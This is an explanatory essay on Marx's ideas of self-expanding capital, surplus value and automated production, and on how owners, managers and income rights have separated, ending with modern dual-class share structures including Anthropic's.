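# Marx on Self-Expanding Capital and Automated Production, and What It Says About an Economy Without People

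## What Marx meant by value, capital and surplus value

Karl Marx (1818–1883) was a German philosopher and critic of political economy, the discipline that became economics. His main work, *Capital*, is a study of economies in which firms produce for profit and most people live by selling their work. In it he described capital as value that expands itself: an owner invests money to get more back, then invests the larger sum. In an 1858 notebook, he had imagined production run by a system of machines, with direct human labour playing only a small part. Later writers combined these ideas and forecast an economy that accumulates for its own sake and no longer needs workers, consumers or even owners.

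A decoupled economy, in this sense, would keep growing even if people did no work, bought nothing and made no decisions, because firms, or whatever took their place, would go on producing, trading and reinvesting.

Whether Marx's theory supports such a forecast depends on what he meant by a few terms, most of which he used more narrowly than people ordinarily do. "Value" causes the most confusion.

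### Use value and value

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx starts with the commodity, a useful thing that someone produces for exchange. Its usefulness is its use value. A coat, for example, has a use value because it keeps its wearer warm. For Marx, a thing has a use value whether the want it meets comes "from the stomach or from fancy", and whether it meets that want directly, as bread does, or indirectly, as an oven does. Air has a use value but is not a commodity, because nobody made it. A dinner cooked at home has a use value and took work, but it is not a commodity either, because the cook does not exchange it.

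Exchange value is the rate at which one commodity trades for another. In Marx's example, one coat trades for 20 yards of linen. He argues that the two can be equated only if they have something in common. This cannot be their material or their usefulness, because exchange disregards both. A hundred pounds' worth of iron is as good as a hundred pounds' worth of gold. He concludes that the common element is the human labour that produced them. He calls this element value, and it appears in exchange as price. Critics dispute the inference to labour, and much of the later argument about automation depends on who is right.

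For Marx, the labour that creates value is abstract labour, meaning labour taken only as a share of society's total, whatever its particular kind. He sets the kind aside because tailoring and weaving differ as much as coats and linen do. A payroll clerk does something similar when she enters a baker's hour and a driver's hour in the same column. Skilled work counts as a multiple of simple work.

For Marx, a good's value depends on the labour time normally needed to make it, so slow workers do not make more valuable goods. When power looms roughly halved the labour needed to weave cloth in England, hand-loom weavers still took as long as before to make the same cloth, but an hour of their work now counted as half an hour and their cloth lost half its value. Marx adds that diamonds might be worth less than bricks if someone found a way to turn carbon into diamonds with little labour.

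Better machinery therefore produces more goods and lowers the value of each. Later in *Capital Volume One*, Marx supposes an invention that lets a spinner get through 36 pounds of cotton in the six hours that 6 pounds used to take. The spinner makes six times as much yarn but adds the same amount of new value. It is central to Marx's theory that material wealth can multiply while the new value that workers create stays the same.

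### Labour-power, surplus value and capital

Marx sought to explain how employers can make a profit even if every commodity trades at its full value. His answer is that they buy labour-power, the capacity to work, whose use creates more value than it costs. Workers sell this capacity for a wage. Marx distinguishes it from work itself, just as the capacity for digestion is distinct from digestion. A delivery driver on a weekly wage, for example, sells a week of availability, but the wage doesn't fix how many parcels the firm gets delivered in that week.

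The value of labour-power is the labour time needed to produce what the worker lives on. That covers food, clothing and housing, the upkeep of the children who will replace the worker, and any training the job requires. It can exceed the bare physical minimum because Marx includes a "historical and moral element", the standard of comfort that workers in a given country have come to regard as necessary.

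In Marx's example, a worker's daily necessities take six hours to produce and cost three shillings, so the employer pays him three shillings a day. But the working day lasts twelve hours. In the first six hours the worker adds enough value to cover his wage, and in the other six he adds another three shillings, which the employer keeps. This excess is surplus value, which Marx considered the source of all profit. The employer has not cheated the worker, because he paid the full value of the labour-power he bought. The worker accepts the deal because he is free in a double sense: he is free to sell his labour-power, and he has nothing else to sell.

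Machines and materials become capital only when they are used to produce surplus value. In *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, Marx compares this to a chair with a velvet cover, which may serve as a throne but is not a throne simply because it is a chair. A sewing machine in a spare room is a tool, but the same model is capital in a garment factory that bought it to make shirts and sell them at a profit. The factory makes shirts only as a means to surplus value. In *Capital*, Marx went further and called value in this endless process of expansion an "automatic subject".

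Marx divides an employer's outlay into constant capital, which is spent on machines, buildings and materials, and variable capital, which is spent on wages. He calls the first kind constant because using a machine or material adds no value beyond what it was already worth. A machine that costs £1,000 and lasts 1,000 days passes on £1 of value to each day's product, and never more than £1,000 in all, however useful it is. The price of constant capital can still change, as when a bad harvest doubles the price of cotton. He calls the second kind variable because the workers hired with it add more value than they are paid.

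Marx calls the ratio of constant to variable capital the organic composition of capital. It is high for an automated bakery that spends £9 on ovens and flour for every £1 of wages, and low for a hairdresser who spends £1 on premises and scissors for every £4 of wages. In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx adds that the money ratio can differ even when the technique is the same. For example, copper costs more than iron, even if the same number of workers handle the same mass of either metal. The money ratio therefore counts as organic composition only so far as it reflects technique, so a new oven that replaces two bakers raises the organic composition, but a jump in the price of flour does not.

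### One firm in numbers

Take a firm that spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages. Its workers add 40 of new value. Of that, 20 replaces their wages and 20 is surplus value. The rate of surplus value, surplus over wages, is 100 per cent. The rate of profit compares the same surplus with the whole outlay:

rate of profit = surplus value ÷ (constant capital + variable capital) = 20 ÷ (80 + 20) = 20 per cent

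Now let the firm automate, with the total outlay and the rate of surplus value unchanged.

| Machines and materials | Wages | Value the workers add | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| 95 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

*Capital Vol. III* gives the case with 80 and 20, where the 20 stands for twenty labourers, and *Capital Vol. III Part II* gives the case with 95 and 5. The bottom row follows by arithmetic, and "no wages" there means no workers. If the workers in the middle row worked for nothing, they would still add 10, and the firm would make 10 on an outlay of 95, or about 10.5 per cent.

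The zero in the table depends on the premise that living labour is the sole source of surplus value. Marx wrote in *Capital Vol. III* that if a capital made up of nine parts machinery to one part wages produced as much surplus value as one with the proportions reversed, value would have to come from something other than labour, and political economy would be "deprived of every rational basis". The table assumes that machines create no value, so it cannot serve as evidence for that claim.

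The table also does not predict what a single automated firm would earn. Marx compares five capitals of 100 each, with wage bills of 20, 30, 40, 15 and 5. Together they produce 110 of surplus value on 500, an average of 22 per cent. Marx argues that competition evens out the rates, because investors will not accept 5 per cent when they could earn 40. Prices shift until every capital earns 22 per cent, and the most automated of the five sells its product well above its value. In effect, it draws on surplus value produced by other firms' workers. If a firm with no workers replaced it, total surplus value would fall only to 105, and the workerless firm would earn 21 per cent like the others. On Marx's theory, then, a robot factory can be profitable in an economy full of workers, and the zero applies only when every firm has replaced all its workers.

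How fast the average rate of profit falls as automation spreads depends on how capital is divided among industries. In another of Marx's examples, four capitals earn an average of 22½ per cent when they are equal in size, but only about 13 per cent when most of the money is in the most automated one.

Total profit can also grow while the rate of profit falls. Marx imagines a country whose constant capital rises from 4 million to 15 million while its wage bill rises from 2 million to 3 million. The rate of profit halves, from 33⅓ to 16⅔ per cent, but total profit grows by half because there are more workers. He expected this to happen because he thought accumulation would employ more people in total, even as each of them worked with more machinery. His law concerns labour's shrinking share of the outlay and does not cover the row with no workers.

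### The texts and their standing

Marx published only some of the writing that readers now quote, and the passages most relevant to automation come from manuscripts he never prepared for print.

| Text | Written | First published | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grundrisse* ("outlines") | 1857–58 | 1939–41 | Working notebooks |
| *Capital*, volume I | To 1867 | 1867 | Marx finished it and later revised it |
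| *Capital*, volume II | 1860s to 1881 | 1885 | Engels's edition of mostly fragmentary manuscripts |
| *Capital*, volume III | Mainly 1864–65 | 1894 | Engels's edition of an incomplete first draft |

The *Grundrisse* contains the 1858 passage on a system of machines. According to Musto's *Dissemination and Reception of the Grundrisse in the World* (2008), Marx put the notebooks aside in May 1858 and almost never drew on them again once he had written his next book. His friend and collaborator Friedrich Engels probably never read them. The Moscow edition of 1939–41 ran to three thousand copies, few of which left the Soviet Union. An East Berlin edition followed in 1953, but a wide readership came only in the late 1960s and the full English translation in 1973, so the generation that took up the machine passage was reading a text that earlier Marxists had never seen.

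Marx had not yet settled his terms when he wrote the notebooks. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, points out that they still lack a clear distinction between abstract labour and particular kinds of work, which Marx fixed only in 1859. The definitions above come from the later texts, so reading them back into 1858 is risky.

Volume I is the most reliable source because it was the only volume published in Marx's lifetime. Engels wrote in his preface to *Capital Volume II* that at best one manuscript for that volume was ready for the press. Volume III is more doubtful. Heinrich compared it with Marx's draft, which was published only in 1992, and found unmarked changes on practically every page (*Engels' Edition of the Third Volume of Capital and Marx's Original Manuscript*, 1996). Engels turned seven chapters into 52 and made loose remarks on crises look like a nearly finished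 theory. But Heinrich regards the basic argument for a falling rate of profit, which includes the example of the firm with 80 and 20, as adequately worked out in the original.

Readers also disagree about what kind of book *Capital* is. Battistoni (2025) recounts in *The Making and Remaking of Karl Marx's "Capital"* that for much of the twentieth century most readers took it as economics built on a labour theory of value. In the 1960s German students began to read it as a critique of economics, and their work led to the value-form reading, which centres on the peculiar social form that wealth takes under capitalism. The choice of reading affects what the zero in the bottom row of the table means. It is roughly a claim about profits on the older reading, but closer to a claim about which societies would still count as capitalist on the newer one.

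### Workers, consumers, owners

Forecasts of a decoupled economy tend to combine the claims that it would need no workers, no consumers, and no owners or managers. Each of these claims could be true or false separately.

Producing without workers is different from making a profit without them. Case studies of automated factories are evidence about production, but they reveal little about profit, because a firm without workers can prosper among firms that employ people whether or not Marx was right. The relevant evidence on profit is the argument over what creates value, along with mathematical models in which labour is set to zero throughout the economy to see what is left. Statistics on wages and profits also help, but they describe economies that still employ most adults, so they can show the direction of change but not its end point.

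Whether capital depends on consumers is a question about sales. A firm has to turn its goods back into money, a step Marx calls realization, so its product must be useful to a buyer. That buyer may be another firm. For example, a mine sells ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a maker of mining machines, which sells machines to the mine. Economists can use models that separate the industries making means of production from those making consumer goods to test whether such a loop could keep growing while household purchases shrink. They can use investment statistics to check whether this has begun. Trials that pay people an income without work are also relevant, because such people would remain consumers after they had stopped being workers.

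In his draft of the 1860s, Marx copied a passage by the socialist J. F. Bray, who wrote in 1839 that if every capitalist in the United Kingdom vanished at once, no wealth would vanish with them. "It is the capital, and not the capitalist, that is essential" to the producer, Bray concluded. He was arguing that workers need not maintain a class of owners. This does not show that production could run with nobody in charge, because owning and managing are different jobs, and an economy might keep one without the other. Marx's remarks on the capitalist's role are relevant to this distinction, as are case studies of businesses that hand their decisions to AI. In those cases, the relevant facts are who holds legal title to the business and who can still overrule the system or switch it off.

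## Capital as an "automatic subject" in Marx's text

Marx introduced the phrase "automatic subject" in chapter 4 of *Capital Volume One*, two chapters before he explained where profit comes from. At that point he had discussed commodities and money but not factories or wage-workers, and the only people in his account were buyers and sellers.

### £100 that comes back as £110

Marx compares two ways of using money. In the first, a farmer sells a quarter of corn for £3 and spends the money on clothes. Marx writes this as C–M–C, from commodity to money to commodity. The £3 now belongs to the clothes merchant, and if the farmer wants another £3, he has to sell more corn. The corn and the clothes normally have the same value, but the exchange still makes sense because they have different uses and the farmer wanted clothes.

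A cotton merchant does things in the opposite order. He buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110, which Marx writes as M–C–M. The merchant advances his £100 rather than spending it, "with the sly intention of getting it back again". The trade would be pointless if he got back only £100, because one sum of money differs from another only in size. Marx therefore gives the full form as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM, the original sum plus an increment. The increment, here £10, is surplus value.

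The farmer's transaction ends once he has his clothes, but the merchant's has no natural end. His £110 is a limited sum, just as the £100 was, and whatever reason he had for turning £100 into £110 is an equally good reason to put the £110 through the same circuit. At 10 per cent a turn he would have £121, then £133.10, and after 25 turns about £1,083. The circuit itself never gives him a reason to stop, and Marx concludes that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits". He found the same contrast in Aristotle, who distinguished household management, which needs only a certain stock of useful things, from money-making, which can go on for ever.

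"No limits" means only that if someone is aiming at more value, no particular sum will satisfy that aim. The circuit can still break off if the cotton doesn't sell. The merchant may also spend his £110 on himself, in which case it stops being capital, or lock it away, where Marx says it would not grow by a farthing before doomsday. Chapter 4 does not explain why anyone would have to keep aiming at more value. Marx explains this later in the book, where he argues that competition ruins producers who fail to expand.

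### The phrase in German, French and English

Up to this point the merchant buys and sells. Marx then changes the grammar so that value itself is the thing that moves. It takes the form of money, then cotton, then money again, and grows along the way. Because it passes through these forms without getting lost, he writes, it turns into an "automatic subject". He calls value a subject twice more in the same passage, and says that it has acquired the "occult quality" of adding value to itself and "lays golden eggs".

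The wording differs considerably between editions. The German appears in a Berlin printing of volume I, Marx's *Der Produktionsprozeß des Kapitals* (1928). Association Culturelle Joseph Jacquemotte's *Marx, à mesure* (2024) reprints Joseph Roy's French translation, which Marx revised. Hudis (2005), in *The Death of the Death of the Subject*, quotes the modern English version, which Ben Fowkes published in 1976.

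| Edition | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *automatisches Subjekt* (automatic subject) | *Subjekt* (subject) | *übergreifendes Subjekt* (overarching subject) |
| French, 1872–75 | no equivalent | *substance automatique* (automatic substance) | *la valeur, devenue capital* (value, having become capital) |
| English, 1887 | automatically active character | active factor | active factor |
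| English, 1976 | automatic subject | subject | dominant subject |

Readers of the first English translation therefore never saw the phrase that later interpreters relied on so heavily. German readers had a different problem, because *Subjekt* is ambiguous. It can mean a conscious self or, in an older sense, whatever bears certain properties or undergoes certain changes, much like the subject of a sentence. The Berlin printing of 1928 has short explanations in brackets after the difficult words. It explains "automatic subject" as "a being with its own motion" and the second "subject" as "the bearer", without mentioning a mind in either case.

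The French version matters most because Marx worked on it himself. Hudis points out that Marx removed all three references to value as a subject, and connects the change with the Paris Commune, the workers' government that ran the city for two months in 1871. In Hudis's view, the Commune had drawn Marx's attention to workers as the people who could make history.

The dates fit that explanation poorly, because Marx's second German edition also came out after the Commune, in 1872–73, and still has "automatic subject". He may instead have wanted to spare his French readers some Hegelian vocabulary. In March 1872 he wrote to his French publisher that the public there was "always impatient to conclude" and might give up during the difficult first chapters. Engels disliked the French text. In letters that the IMHO Journal quotes, he told Marx it would be a big mistake to use it as a model for an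 English one, and Marx answered that some of its passages were better than the German.

In the French edition, Marx still describes value as a substance that moves itself and lays golden eggs. But he writes that value *seems* to have acquired its occult quality ("semble avoir acquis"), whereas in the German it does acquire it. That added verb is better evidence for Hudis's view than the missing nouns are.

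Princeton University Press published the newest English version in September 2024. Its translator, Paul Reitter, and its editor, Paul North, whom Endter and Knatz (2024) interviewed, based it on the second German edition rather than the French. In that German text, value is a subject in all three places. An appendix lists some of the significant changes Marx made for French readers.

### Where the extra £10 comes from

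At the end of Chapter 4, Marx writes that M–C–M′ describes capital of every kind, but only as it appears "prima facie" in circulation. The French version reads "as it shows itself in circulation". The next two chapters explain why he added this qualification.

In chapter 5, Marx asks whether buying and selling alone could produce the extra £10. To the people he bought from and sold to, the cotton merchant was just an ordinary buyer or seller. Only the merchant sees a circuit that begins and ends with money, so the order of the steps can't create the value. Cheating doesn't create it either. It can make one trader rich at another's expense, but it can't enrich traders as a class. In one of Marx's examples, a man swaps wine worth £40 for corn worth £50. He gains £10 and the other man loses £10, so the total value is still £90.

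In the following chapter, Marx traces this increase in value to the use of labour-power, a commodity that the owner of the money buys. Suppose a mill owner advances £100, of which £80 goes on cotton and machinery and £20 on wages. If the spinners add £30 of new value, the yarn sells for £110. The £100 has become £110, as in the formula, but on Marx's account the extra £10 came from the spinners' labour.

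Lending hides this completely. A lender hands over £100 and gets back £110 without ever having to see cotton or spinners. Marx writes this shorter circuit as M–M′. He mentions it only in passing in Chapter 4, but in *Capital Vol. III* he treats it as the extreme case of a fetish, a thing that people credit with powers that come from their own social relations. Money seems to yield interest as a pear tree bears pears, which Marx calls an "automatic fetish".

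His main target there is Richard Price, an eighteenth-century writer on the national debt. Price had calculated that a penny lent at 5 per cent compound interest at the birth of Christ would have grown by his own day into more than 150 million earths of solid gold. Marx objected that Price had treated capital as a "self-regulating automaton", a number that increases itself, and had forgotten that somebody has to produce the interest. Marx drafted this before he published volume I, so he had already ridiculed the literal belief in self-expanding capital when he put the phrase "automatic subject" into print. That makes it hard to read the phrase as his own considered account of where growth comes from.

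### Postone's reading and its critics

The phrase owes much of its present importance to Moishe Postone's *Time, Labor and Social Domination* (1993). The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had described history as the work of a subject that develops by its own activity. The Marxist Georg Lukács gave that role to the working class, and Postone, who started from Marx's 1858 notebook on machines, gave it to capital. As Nesbitt explains in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject*, Postone thought the deepest form of domination under capitalism is impersonal, a pressure to keep value expanding that falls on everyone, including those who benefit from it.

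Postone called the mechanism a treadmill. Suppose the normal rate in shirt-making is ten shirts an hour, and one firm finds a way to make twenty. As long as its rivals are still making ten, shirts sell at close to the old price, and an hour's work in the leading firm brings in almost twice as much as an hour elsewhere. The rivals must copy the method or go out of business. Once they all have, twenty an hour is normal, each shirt has half its former value, and an hour's work produces the same value as it did at the start. The firms make twice as many shirts and still have the same reason to look for the next improvement.

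This treadmill account explains well how people can drive a process that none of them can stop alone. It follows from competition and Marx's definition of value, so it doesn't depend on chapter 4 or the phrase "automatic subject". It also doesn't support the idea that capital could do without workers. In Postone's account, as Hudis summarises it, living labour remains capital's only source of value even as firms keep trying to use less of it.

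Hudis thinks Postone mistook a stage in Marx's argument for its conclusion. Chapter 4 deals with circulation, where value seems to grow by itself. When Marx turns to production, he finds that this growth depends on workers, who can resist, and he stops calling value the subject.

The last line of chapter 4 supports Hudis, as do the next two chapters. But Hudis goes too far in confining the idea to circulation. A note introducing an online reprint of Bonefeld's *Capital as subject and the existence of labor* (1995) quotes Marx's 1863 manuscripts on production. Marx writes there that past labour, in the form of tools and materials, comes to rule the people now working with them, and "the relation of subject and object is inverted". Marx also writes in chapter 4 that industrial capital follows the same circuit as the merchant's. The mill owner's £100 really does come back as £110, and he sends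 it round again. Marx went on to correct the impression that the money grows without help from anything outside the circuit.

The Brighton magazine Aufheben, in *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination* (2007), objected to Postone's method. Postone held that the opening categories of *Capital* give its essence and that the later volumes move towards surface appearances. The reviewers complained that this protects his reading from any contrary evidence in volume III, where, according to David McNally, Marx dismantles the "myth of self-birthing capital". The passage on Price supports McNally's view. The reviewers also noted that Postone claimed to explain the Soviet Union and late twentieth-century capitalism without analysing either in detail. That complaint is serious against a theory of history but weaker against a reading of Marx.

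Werner Bonefeld (2014) gives a different account of the subject in *Critical Theory and the Critique of Political Economy*, where he argues that capital is human practice in an inverted form. He compares it to religion. Believers may really submit to a god, but to understand their submission one has to study the believers. Similarly, people really do have to obey prices and profits, which are only the results of their own actions. He explains how £100 becomes £120 by pointing to labour-power, and behind that to a class of people who can live only by selling it. He argues that Postone never explains how labour came to take this form. For Bonefeld, the law of value has no independent reality and "does not dominate anything and anyone".

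This reading fits the sequence from chapter 4 to chapter 6 better than Postone's does, because it keeps the compulsion and also explains where it comes from. But it is of limited use to anyone interested in an economy without people. If capital is by definition a relation between human beings, then machines that traded with one another and reinvested the proceeds would not be capital. That definition affects what we call such an economy, but leaves open whether one could run.

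### Irony, Hegel and the factory

Some readers think Marx was joking, and his comparisons do seem meant to be funny. Besides the golden eggs, he compares the £100 to God the Father and the £10 to God the Son. The £100 becomes capital only by producing the £10, so the father comes into being through the son, and at once the two merge into a single £110.

Bensch, in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“*, disagrees, and insists that Marx's use of "substance" and "subject" is not accidental, metaphorical or ironic. Hegel had written that one must grasp the true as subject as well as substance. Bensch thinks Marx took over this structure but held that what Hegel called the true is the false.

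In Bensch's account, capital resembles both a substance and a subject. It resembles a substance, something that is its own cause, because its result is also its precondition. Capital is accumulated surplus value, and owners advance it to get more surplus value, which they accumulate in turn. It resembles a subject because it sustains itself by consuming something other than itself, as a living thing does when it eats. Capital consumes use values, the useful things that go into production. Bensch concludes that production under capitalism serves to preserve capital, which it can do only by enlarging it, and no longer serves to keep people alive and well.

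Marx could joke about the belief that money breeds and still think that the circuit really has the circular form Bensch describes. Bensch's version also has the advantage that it doesn't require capital to have a mind, since a thing can maintain itself by consuming other things without wanting anything.

In *Automatic subject*, Micaloni (2024) extends the comparison to Marx's chapter on large-scale industry. In this reading, "automatic" means able to move itself, rather than merely responding when someone pushes a button. Micaloni argues that capital gradually takes subjectivity away from workers in the factory, a process Marx calls real subsumption. An employer who hires weavers but leaves their methods unchanged controls only their time and their product. Putting them on machines that set the pace reorganises the work itself.

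That agrees well with the manuscripts of 1863, and it answers Hudis's complaint that the phrase does not apply to production. But when a weaver loses control over the pace of work, other people have taken over her decisions. An engineer has built some of the decisions she used to make into the loom, and a manager makes most of the others, so her loss of control does not mean that capital has acquired a will.

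### Motion, aims and agency

Chapter 4 clearly describes capital as a "subject" in the sense of a process that feeds itself, since the money that comes out of each turn goes into the next. The text gives much less support to the idea that capital is a being in its own right, with its own aims, because wherever the circuit involves an aim, Marx attributes it to a person. He writes that the expansion of value becomes the owner's "subjective aim", and that capital has consciousness and a will only as personified in the capitalist.

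Still, it seems natural to talk about what capital wants, because its growth looks like the pursuit of a goal, although only the owners have goals. Take two owners who each start with £100 and make 10 per cent a turn. One spends his profit every time and the other reinvests it. After 25 turns the first still has £100 and the second has about £1,083, more than nine-tenths of their combined money. Someone who looked only at the money would see a strong tendency towards growth, and would still see it if either owner died and left his fortune to an heir with the same habits. Competition strengthens the pattern by ruining some of the owners who don't reinvest.

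Agency also requires the ability to notice that a plan is failing and change it. When cotton stops selling, the merchant, not M–C–M′, notices this and switches to wool or keeps his money.

In chapter 4, capital's "automatic" growth still depends on people. In the simplest circuit, a merchant buys cotton from one person and sells it to another. Chapter 6 adds the worker. Marx was describing growth that all of these people carry out but none of them controls. Anyone who uses the phrase "automatic subject" to forecast an economy without people has to show, on other grounds, that something else could replace each of these participants.

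## Whether capital needs capitalists

The owner looks like the easiest person in the circuit to replace. If a merchant dies or sells up, someone else can send his £100 round again. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that he dealt with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories", meaning people who act out what an economic role requires. He added that he did not hold individuals responsible for social relations that had made them what they were. His theory is about what a factory owner does when he runs a factory, whatever his character or his opinion of factories.

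### The role and the person who fills it

In chapter 4, Marx compares the capitalist with a miser. Both want more money without limit, but the miser hoards his and the capitalist keeps reinvesting his. In chapter 24, Marx adds that the miser's greed is a quirk of character, while the capitalist's is the effect of a "social mechanism" in which he is only one of the wheels. Competition compels him to keep extending his capital just to preserve it.

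Suppose two mills each spend £10,000 a year and sell their cloth for £11,000. One owner decides to pay an extra £500 in wages, which halves his profit to £500. He has less to reinvest, so his rival's mill gradually outgrows his, but he still makes money and nothing forces him to stop. Then other firms find a cheaper method, and the price of cloth falls by 5 per cent. Each mill now takes in £10,450. The ordinary mill makes £450, and the one paying higher wages loses £50. Its owner can cut the wages, cover the loss from his own pocket for a while, or sell to someone who will cut them.

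The more profit an owner has to spare, the longer they can be generous before competition hurts them. An owner with a patent or few rivals can be generous for decades, which Marx tends to obscure when he writes about the coercive laws of competition.

His best evidence comes from the Factory Act of 1833, which limited the hours of children and young people in textile mills. In chapter 10, Marx recounts that manufacturers who obeyed the act repeatedly complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of their "false brethren" who did not. Parliament passed a stricter act in 1844, also under pressure from workers campaigning for a ten-hour day and landowners angry with the manufacturers. Marx concludes that overwork does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist. The episode supports him, but it also shows that a mill owner who could not afford to shorten hours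 alone could do so if the law made his rivals shorten theirs.

Marx thought that owners always filled the role imperfectly. An owner chooses how much profit to spend on himself and how much to reinvest, and Marx calls this choice a "deliberate act". In early eighteenth-century Manchester, a manufacturer who gave his guests a pint of foreign wine drew comment from his neighbours. By the end of the century, manufacturers were spending freely. Marx thought that some display had become a business necessity, since a man who looks rich can borrow more easily. The role requires only that enough of the profit goes back into the business. An investment fund has no household to support, so in this respect it would fill the role better than a manufacturer.

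Socialists such as Bray said that production needed capital but not capitalists. In his draft of the 1860s, Marx wrote that economists invite this reply when they define capital as tools and materials. In Marx's own sense, capital confronts the worker as someone else's property, and in the *Grundrisse* he rejected the socialists' claim. He argued there that capital can be separated from any individual capitalist, but not from the capitalist as such, meaning whoever occupies the position of owner facing the worker.

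### The conductor and the orchestra

In Volume III, Marx asks how much the capitalist has to do. Suppose a manufacturer borrows £1,000 and makes a profit of £150. The lender receives £50 in interest for owning the money, and the manufacturer keeps £100 for using it. In chapter 23 (*Capital Vol. III Part V*), Marx argues that this division changes how all owners think about their profit. A manufacturer who uses his own £1,000 also starts to count £50 as his return for owning it and £100 as his reward for running the business. Running the business then looks like a job that an owner can hire someone else to do.

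Marx divides the work of management into co-ordination and supervision. Any large workshop needs someone to co-ordinate it, whoever owns it. Supervision means making people work, and it arises because they are working for someone else's benefit. Marx thought it reached its peak under slavery. Neither task requires ownership, just as the conductor of an orchestra need not own the instruments. Marx also quotes a description of the *villicus*, the manager of a Roman estate, who bought and sold, gave orders in his master's absence and was himself a slave. A manager can therefore be someone else's property, which is also the legal position of an AI system that a company puts in charge of a shop.

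Marx had evidence from the English co-operative factories, whose workers owned the business and paid a manager. Their public accounts, which he followed up to 1864, showed above-average profits, even though some of the factories paid much higher interest than private manufacturers did. After every crisis, bankrupt manufacturers also took jobs managing their former factories, often for their creditors. Engels added a note about one who went to work for his former employees, who had taken over the factory as a co-operative.

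These cases show that a factory can run without an owner in charge. The comparison of profits is weaker evidence, because Marx gives no figures for the co-operatives, and those that had already failed may not have left accounts for him to read.

In chapter 27, also in *Capital Vol. III Part V*, Marx discusses joint-stock companies, which raise money by selling shares. Their managers run other people's capital, and their shareholders receive the profit merely for owning it. He had already concluded in chapter 23 that "only the functionary remains and the capitalist disappears as superfluous". The capitalist disappears only from production, however, and still receives dividends.

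Engels added an example to this chapter, the United Alkali Trust, which had brought all of Britain's alkali production into one company. The owners of more than thirty separate works exchanged them for shares worth about £5 million. The technical managers stayed, and a general management took over the business decisions. Owners who had run their own works now held shares that entitled them to part of the whole company's profits.

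Engels came closer to the modern forecast in *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific*. He argued that salaried employees now performed all the capitalist's social functions, leaving the capitalist only to collect dividends and gamble on the stock exchange. In his view, capitalism was making capitalists superfluous, as it had already done to workers. But he did not expect capital to operate on its own. He thought production remained capitalist under companies, trusts and even state ownership because people still worked for wages, and he wanted society to take it over.

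Marx, too, saw the joint-stock company as a step towards ownership by the "associated producers". So far he has been wrong, since it is still the normal form of large business more than 150 years later. He and Engels showed that owners had become unnecessary to production, but their right to dividends had never depended on their being needed.

Losing the owner-manager did not weaken the drive to expand, either. Marx thought that people who handle other people's money take larger risks than an owner who "anxiously weighs the limitations of his private capital". He also noted that a joint-stock company can survive on a return no higher than ordinary interest, and that such companies often have a lot of machinery per worker. A highly automated company whose shareholders accept that return could therefore survive on less than the average rate of profit.

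Marx remarks that company directors tended to be paid more the less supervision they did. He cites Timothy Abraham Curtis, whose bankruptcy papers showed an income of £800 to £900 a year from directorships. Someone has to be able to dismiss a director like Curtis, and that power is separate from both the work of management and the right to a dividend.

### Managing, deciding and receiving the income

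The owner of a business can manage it from day to day and receive its income. He can also decide who manages it, whether to sell it and how much of the profit to reinvest. Marx argues that an employee can take over the day-to-day management while the owner still receives the income, but he says much less about who makes those decisions. He calls the joint-stock company "private production without the control of private property", which suggests that shareholders no longer make them. But a creditor who hires a bankrupt manufacturer to run the factory he used to own plainly still does.

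The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means took up the question in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance and concluded that managers controlled 44 per cent of them, because the shares were so widely scattered that no owner held enough to overrule the managers. In these companies the managers ran the business and also made most of the decisions, while the shareholders were left with the income.

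Since then, pension funds, index funds and other institutions have come to hold most of the shares in large American companies. This has concentrated the votes again, but the people who cast them now do so on behalf of others. Through a fund, a teacher with a pension may own a small part of several thousand companies, most of which she probably could not name. She will eventually receive some of their profits, but she has no say in how they are run.

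Founders of technology companies have often done the opposite, keeping control of decisions while selling much of their claim to the income. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) describes the rocket company SpaceX, which sold the public shares with one vote each, while Elon Musk and a few insiders hold shares with ten votes each. Musk has a claim on about 42 per cent of the company's cash flow and controls more than 80 per cent of the votes.

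Such arrangements are becoming common. In 2025, 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades, according to data in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, because founders of the most promising companies are also best placed to insist on it. But the figures are evidence against a simple account in which owners who make the decisions gradually disappear.

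### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its filing describes five classes of share, and the four below show how far the company has separated voting rights from income.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the seven co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
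| F (one share) | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% on almost everything that shareholders decide, except the trust's directors | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The co-founders' share of the income is small for a founder-controlled company. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of the company, which implies that the seven together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. Together they would then own about 2 per cent of the company and still hold 50.1 per cent of the vote.

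The trust separates votes from income more completely. Its share entitles it to no income, yet it elects four of the seven directors. The trustees include a former head of the US central bank and a Harvard physicist, and they choose their own successors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes one check on the trustees. If they appoint one particular director of their four, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold approval and put the matter to an employee vote.

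Managers run Anthropic, the trustees and co-founders choose the directors who oversee them, and most of the income belongs to investors who can decide very little. Marx described the separation of management from ownership, but he did not foresee a trust like this one, whose members choose most of a company's directors without receiving any of its profit.

The co-founders' control still depends on particular people. If most of them cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. Their share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the holding company. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the trust's rules may limit its power. Shortly before the filing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement containing those rules was not public.

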